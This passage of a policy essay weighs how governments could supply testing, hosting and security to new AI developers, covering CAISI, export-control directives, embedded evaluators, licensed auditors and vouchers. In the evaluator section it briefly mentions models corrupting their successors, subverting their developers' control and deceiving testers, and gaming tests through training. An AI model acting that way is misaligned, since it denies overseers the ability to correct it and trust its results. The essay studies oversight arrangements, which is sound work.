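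In July, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for their lists of partners with early access to their most powerful hacking models. CNBC relied on two unnamed sources, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official responded that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. Both accounts could be accurate, because approving a list of partners is formally different from approving a release, and a request can be voluntary in law but hard to refuse a few weeks after the government has shut down a competitor's models.

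Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that the administration decided to show the details of its August testing framework only to participating companies. In September, the administration asked for US testing to come before testing by the UK's AISI. A developer that agrees either gives AISI less time to test or releases its model later.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would report to the heads of the same two offices that had asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By November, according to ABC News, CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House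 might alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry, while others hoped that the center would gain prominence and money.

### Leverage without hosting

The June directive is weak evidence that developers should decline free services. It rested on export-control powers, and the state was not hosting Anthropic's models, so a developer that declines every government service could receive the same directive.

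Free testing did not protect Anthropic either. In the weeks before Fable's launch, the company, the US government, AISI and private firms tested the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Transformer reports that CAISI also seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. According to the Daily Signal, Anthropic said CAISI's researchers agreed that its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Nothing in these accounts suggests that CAISI's results prompted the directive. The NSA's part is more troubling because the agency also runs the government's classified tests and offers contractors free security services.

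Both interventions were more closely tied to the models' abilities than to their developers' use of government help. A source told Axios that officials stepped in over GPT-5.6 because it had "Mythos-like" capability. A new developer with a model well behind the frontier would probably have avoided both interventions, but it might face one later if its models improve and officials keep the same threshold.

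OpenAI's case is harder to interpret. The company had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before the action against Anthropic, so fear of a similar directive cannot fully explain its cooperation. But it surely knew that refusing carried risks. The Brennan Center makes this point about developers in general under the voluntary framework, who may legally release a model over the government's objections but know they could face legal and financial retaliation.

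There is stronger evidence about the testers' own dependence on government. Between April and November, CAISI lost two heads, stopped publishing and came under closer White House direction. A new developer counting on a public CAISI report to reassure its customers would not have got one. This happened to one agency under one administration, and AISI kept publishing test results throughout the same period. Even so, a developer choosing a free tester should consider how easily politicians can stop it from publishing.

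### What hosting would add

In June, the government had to stretch its legal powers. Mayer Brown found that the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

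The Commerce Department often sends private letters of this kind to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this one unprecedented in breadth because it applied to every foreign national in the world. The public learned of it only because Anthropic announced it.

A government that hosted a developer's model could stop it without any new legal theory. If the government held part of a split key, it could decline to unlock the weights. It could also delay approving an update. Because a slow review is not an order, the developer would have trouble challenging it in court, or even proving that the delay was deliberate. The most important thing hosting would add seems to be this physical means of stopping a model, which would leave a judge less to examine than an order would.

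Hosting would also give the government this power over companies that are badly placed to resist it. Anthropic could still sell its other models while Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were offline, and Transformer reports that the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access. Larch has only one model, and senior officials probably wouldn't intervene on its behalf.

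However, a facility that already checks who its customers are could cut off a few suspicious ones, whereas Anthropic had to cut off everyone. A government that can have specific customers cut off might do less damage than one that can only have everyone cut off, although it might also use that power more often. Better protection against theft would not have settled the June dispute, because officials were worried about what users could do with the models.

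### Are cloud companies any safer?

Newcomers already depend on other companies. Most rent their chips, sometimes from competitors. Reflection AI gets part of its computing power from SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI. A cloud company can raise its prices or keep scarce chips for its own models, and it may know a good deal about how fast a customer is growing. A government does not sell a competing chatbot, so it has less reason to take advantage of newcomers' dependence.

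Amazon's role in June shows that a private supplier can also cause political trouble for a developer. Amazon sells Anthropic computing power, has invested in it and develops its own models. It took its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The warning may well have been sincere, since Amazon, as an investor, loses money when Anthropic has to switch off its best products. But a developer worried about its host's influence cannot assume that a private host will stay out of its dealings with the government.

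The main advantage of cloud companies is that there are several to choose from. Suppose moving to another cloud would cost Larch $8 million, and the new cloud would be worth $2 million less to it than its present one. The present cloud could then extract at most $10 million from Larch, compared with $45 million for the public host. A cloud company also cannot ban a product that a former tenant runs elsewhere, and if it breaks a contract, it is liable under laws it did not write.

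A public facility is therefore least dangerous when developers have other hosts to choose from. It becomes much more dangerous if the government also requires a level of security that no private host can offer. Larch would then have to use the facility or close down, and would accept demands costing up to the full value of its business there, or $100 million in the example. This is awkward because free security and testing make the most economic sense alongside a rule that newcomers could not otherwise afford to meet, which is also when the host has the most power over them.

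Using a contractor might not remove either risk. If a cloud company ran the building for the government, as Amazon does for the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, a new developer could depend on both the company and the government.

### A law for CAISI

CAISI has no law of its own defining its duties, which is one reason the White House could sideline it so easily. The AI Security and Innovation Act would give it one. The House Science Committee approved the bill on June 25, 2026, and reports that the vote was 29–0. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no further action.

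The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Security and Innovation Act* (June 16, 2026) would establish CAISI within NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Developers would still take part voluntarily, and the center would have no power to make or enforce rules. Its director would get a seat in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. In June, this access might have given CAISI's technical judgment more weight.

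The draft would also require the center to publish, within 180 days, a definition of the "frontier systems" it covers. Unlike the NSA's classified threshold, this definition would be available to a newcomer trying to tell whether its systems were covered. But the testing agreements are for organizations with a "demonstrated ability" to develop or evaluate such systems, and a company working on its first model may not meet that requirement. The director could still choose to test any other AI system that seemed relevant, so newcomers would depend on the director's discretion.

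The bill would have prevented few of the events of 2026. The Commerce secretary would appoint the director, and the draft sets no fixed term or limits on dismissal, so a future secretary could replace a director as Burns was replaced. The director "may" publish test results but would not have to. The bill would leave the Commerce Department's export-control powers unchanged.

The protection against losing the service is also limited. The draft would authorize $20 million a year, but Congress would have to vote for the money each year. The law would expire after five years. It would let the center hire at most 15 experts outside the normal civil service rules on hiring and pay. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the funding "insufficient" and offered amendments to raise it to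 $100 million and lift the cap on experts, but withdrew both.

Congress could make the center harder to silence by giving its director a fixed term and requiring it to publish at least a summary of each test, with exceptions for dangerous details. Such a statute would mostly protect the center, and developers would still need protection from other government officials. The draft also contains nothing on hosting.

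### Terms, notice and a way out

Published terms would make it harder for a government to press one developer for something it does not ask of others. The terms would have to state who qualifies, what officials may demand, and on what grounds they may suspend the service, but attack methods and test questions could stay secret. A new developer could then compare the government's offer with a cloud company's before spending anything on adapting to it.

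A promise of advance notice would reduce technical and financial dependence. Suppose $25 million of Larch's $35 million moving cost comes from the months when it has no service to sell. If the host has to give six months' notice, Larch can set up elsewhere while its model keeps running, and moving costs $10 million. The most the host could extract from Larch then falls from $45 million to $20 million.

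Any government will want an exception for emergencies, and a broad one would make the promise worthless. The exception could require written reasons, a short time limit and a prompt review by someone outside the agency that made the decision. Anthropic had none of these protections on the evening of June 12. The company has said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

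Larch also needs a contractual right to move its model out. The contract should set a deadline for the facility to release the encrypted weights and limit the grounds on which it can refuse to unlock them. Larch should periodically test its own encrypted copy on another host's machines, because the right to leave is of little use if the software no longer runs anywhere else.

Being able to leave government hosting protects a developer from the government's power as a host, but not from its power as a regulator. The June directive would have applied to Anthropic's models in any data center in the country. If a government is determined to stop a model, a good contract mostly ensures that it has to do so openly, under a law that the developer can challenge.

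### Separating testers from enforcers

Developers will hide flaws from testers if they expect officials to use the results against them. The House draft tries to prevent this. Information that a developer gives the center would be exempt from public records requests, the center could not publish it without the developer's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the developer's related activities.

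This protection covers information that developers share with the center, but it is unclear whether it covers jailbreaks that the testers discover themselves, which are the kind of finding most likely to lead to a ban. It would also not apply to warnings from a competitor or from the NSA, which were the reported sources in June.

However, completely barring testers from sharing findings with the authorities would be a mistake. They might discover that a model could help someone start an epidemic and that its developer planned to release it anyway. Ignoring testers also did harm in June, when the officials who made the decision seem to have paid little attention to the people who had examined the model. A better rule would let testers pass on findings above a stated level of danger, provided they told the developer at the same time and gave it a few days to respond.

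The current organization makes any such separation difficult. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the June directive and heads the department that contains CAISI. Moving CAISI's senior staff to the White House would remove them from Lutnick's authority but place them under the officials who asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. A separation that covered only CAISI would leave out the NSA, whose director decides which models the June executive order covers.

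## Should the government run these services or pay others to?

The government could separate testers from enforcers by having outsiders do the testing. Nonprofits and private firms already study frontier models from inside the companies that build them. Other proposals would use research centers or licensed auditors. For weight security, the main alternative to a government facility is a commercial secure cloud. The government could still pay for any of these, and new developers would benefit most if it did.

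### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders usually test a model when it is nearly finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses some of the worst risks. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, for instance by corrupting its successor. The risk also depends heavily on how well the company monitors its models, which testers cannot learn by questioning the model. Embedded evaluators work inside the developer so that they can see more of what its models do before release and how well it monitors them.

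In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Six METR employees use Anthropic's offices, equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, but Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what falls into those categories.

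METR's staff had begun a study at Anthropic in August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them.

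Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this, and it lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss. A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, replied that the material could speed up other developers and declined to share it with the committee. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

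Companies sometimes redact less. Earlier in 2026, METR studied the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it points out. The subject may explain the difference, since rivals would learn more from how a company speeds up its research than from how it monitors its agents.

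In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert their developers' control. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation. Goodfire analyzes what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) likens Goodfire's role to contract work and argues that the whole program falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised.

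The terms leave OpenAI with a good deal of control. Transluce, a nonprofit, takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs, approves its embedded staff and decides on each request for more access. Transluce has editorial control over its report but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Alarming findings about those models will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board instead. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Both groups can tell readers when such restrictions affected their conclusions.

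Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to the industry and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the job. The objection about authority seems the most serious, but it also applies to AISI, since developers can refuse AISI access. METR did at least publish its findings on Anthropic in November, when CAISI was publishing nothing.

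### Research centers that work for the government

The US government has long-term contracts with federally funded research and development centers, which do technical work for it without being government agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that the Defense Department name some of them, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors under executive order 14409. Its main criticism of the current arrangement is that the director of the NSA helps set the classified standard for frontier models and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

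Under the proposal, the Defense Department would choose the assessors and presumably pay them. Cleared federal agencies would receive the assessments and make the final decision. The public would probably see little, because the benchmark is classified.

These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The same restriction would probably stop Larch, the hypothetical company of 80 people, from hiring one. The centers would be less independent of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so an assessor sponsored by that department might hesitate to contradict the NSA.

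The federation concedes that an extra assessor takes time and money. Time could be the harder problem, because if a research center used ten of the 30 days that the order allows, the deciding agencies would have only 20 left.

### Licensed auditors

The draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI license and oversee private organizations that audit models. According to Transformer, frontier companies would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Companies would probably choose and pay their auditors, as they do their accountants. Nobody had introduced the bill when Transformer wrote about it in the summer of 2026, and a dispute over how far it should override state laws had nearly ended its chances in that Congress.

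Illinois already has a law that will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Most new developers will probably be too small for the law to cover, so they will avoid the expense of an audit but also go without any reassurance it would give customers.

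Auditors need an agreed standard to check against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies do not make standardized safety claims, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report their models' test scores, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. An auditor could still usefully check whether a company ran the tests it said it would, but this would not show that the company's model is safe.

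Weight security is easier to audit than safety. An inspector can check whether each update needs two people's approval, and can test a building's cap on outgoing data by trying to exceed it. RAND has already presented a standard for SL3, so licensed security auditors could probably start work sooner than licensed safety auditors.

### Commercial secure clouds

CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to the biggest developers, announced in July 2026 that it would put its cloud platform inside buildings accredited for classified intelligence. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, reports that the contractor Leidos will handle accreditation, security design and cyber operations. The customers, US intelligence agencies and the Department of War, choose the provider and presumably pay for the service.

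A new AI developer cannot use this cloud to sell its model to the public. The project may help newcomers later, because CoreWeave will learn to run its platform under strict security and could sell a less restrictive version to private companies. CoreWeave has some reason to look for new business, since a few giant customers dominate its commercial sales. But Larch would bring in little revenue, so CoreWeave might not build such a service unless a government promised to pay for a certain number of small tenants.

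With a commercial host, the results that matter are those of security inspections. The host and whoever accredits the building see these results, but a tenant can see them only if its contract entitles it to.

### What could Larch get?

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the tester or host | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free government testing | Government | Government, which also selects the models | Developer and government, and sometimes the public |
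| Embedded evaluators | Usually the evaluators' own funders, with computing from the developer | Developer and evaluator, by agreement | Developer and evaluator, and the public after redactions |
| Federally funded research centers (proposed) | Defense Department | Defense Department | Cleared agencies |
| Licensed auditors | Probably the developer | Probably the developer, from a licensed list | Depends on the law |
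| Commercial secure cloud | Customer | Customer | Host and accreditor, and the customer if its contract says so |
| Vouchers (hypothetical) | Government | Developer | Depends on the voucher's terms |

Embedded evaluators would cost Larch little money, but the groups that supply them have few staff and good reason to focus on the most capable models. METR's exercise in early 2026 covered four of the largest developers. Demand for evaluators is also growing, since Anthropic and other companies have pledged in a White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Even if METR offered to send six people, Larch would have to host one visitor for every 13 employees. Larch may not need embedded evaluators yet, because a model well behind the frontier is less likely to do serious harm inside the company.

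A research center would not need money from Larch or a prior relationship with it. But the center would come only if the government sent it, and the Federation of American Scientists' proposal is for the models the order covers, which are the best at hacking.

An auditor or a commercial cloud would probably accept any customer that could pay, so Larch's lack of standing would matter much less there, and public money could cover the fees. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding. Public money could also help newcomers get embedded evaluators if evaluators had to reserve some places for newcomers in return. Otherwise, the evaluators would probably spend it on more work at the largest companies.

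### Vouchers and lenient testers

With a voucher, the government pays for a service and lets the developer choose the provider. Larch might get $400,000 to spend at any approved testing firm, or a larger sum for hosting at any site that meets SL3. It could not spend the voucher on chips, whereas it could spend any savings from a cash grant on them. It could also take its next voucher to a different provider, so no single host would have as much power over it as a government facility would.

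Vouchers reduce the savings from sharing tests. In the earlier invented example, supporting three testing firms, each with its own $5 million set of tests, would raise the total for ten developers from $7.5 million to $17.5 million. That is about a third of what ten separate sets would cost, and the three firms would be less likely than a single tester to overlook the same danger in every model.

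The greater difficulty is that developers may prefer testers who find fewer flaws. Suppose half of newcomers' models have a serious flaw, which a strict tester finds 80% of the time and a lenient one 40% of the time. Each flaw found costs the developer $3 million in delay and repairs but saves it $1 million in later trouble, a net cost of $2 million. A strict tester costs the developer $800,000 on average and a lenient one $400,000, so the developer saves $400,000 by choosing the lenient one. If each missed flaw does $20 million of harm to other people, choosing the lenient tester increases that harm by $4 million on average.

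Having the government pay does not remove a testing firm's incentive to be lenient, because the firm still needs developers to choose it. It may even strengthen that incentive. Since developers that don't pay have no reason to compare prices, firms may compete on leniency instead.

Pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence of this problem. Factories there used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were usually higher. In a two-year experiment, other factories were randomly assigned auditors who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the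 factories they audited cut their pollution. Measuring a chimney's emissions is much easier than measuring a model's dangerous abilities, but developers who chose and paid their own testers would have a similar reason to pick lenient ones.

A government could likewise assign AI testers at random, but developers would then lose the free choice that makes vouchers attractive. As a compromise, it could let Larch reject one or two assigned firms, in case one of them also works for a competitor.

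Rechecking is harder with so few newcomers. Suppose the government retests ten of each firm's models, finds every flaw in them, and drops any firm that missed at least three of the five flaws that ten models would typically contain. With the figures above, it would catch a lenient firm about 68% of the time and wrongly drop a strict one about 6% of the time. The government could compare firms more quickly by planting a known flaw in a model and sending it to every firm as if it came from a customer. Every firm would then be tested on the same flaw, and the government wouldn't have to retest any models.

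Larch could also hide a bad result and take its model to another tester. The voucher's terms could prevent this by requiring testers to register each test before it begins and publish a short summary afterward. Some developers would decline the voucher, but those that want to reassure a bank or a hospital would have less to lose from publication. Customers could also reward strict testing firms if they knew which ones were strict.

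Hosts can be lenient too, by approving updates without looking at them closely. Developers would like the speed, and the weakness might go unnoticed until a thief used it. A hosting voucher program would therefore need regular inspections of hosts and, ideally, someone who tests their security by trying to break in.

### What only a government can supply

Warnings about foreign spies come largely from intelligence work, so a government cannot simply pay a contractor to produce them. Nevo's IFP essay proposes that US intelligence agencies watch for threats to AI systems and issue regular and emergency reports on plans to steal, alter or sabotage them. It also proposes faster security clearances for key people in the industry, so that they could read the classified parts. Larch may have nobody who could get a clearance quickly. If it used a commercial host with cleared staff, the host could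 act on a warning for all its tenants without telling them what it contained.

Governments' advantage in attack exercises is probably shrinking. Private firms can also test a building's locks or try an employee's stolen password. With models like those that beat AISI's Zero Energy range, private testers should be able to find more unpublished software flaws than before. But they know less than governments about how foreign agencies combine such flaws with bribery and tampered equipment. Nevo also wants the government's exercises to come with a duty to fix critical weaknesses quickly, which a commercial tester cannot impose.

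Contractors such as Leidos can employ cleared staff, but only the government can grant the clearances. Nevo suggests that federal agencies also develop better background checks for people who handle sensitive AI systems, following the precedent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. This might require changes to employment law. If foreign citizens were eligible, these checks would suit AI companies better than clearances would.

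A government can supply all this without owning a data center. Its hackers can test a commercial host's defenses by attacking them, its intelligence agencies can warn the host's cleared staff, and it can let approved private testers use its classified benchmark. Government security rules do not require a government operator, since CoreWeave and Leidos plan to run a private company's platform inside accredited buildings. Nevo thinks an SL5 facility needs government support, but that support could be a long-term contract to rent space in a private facility.
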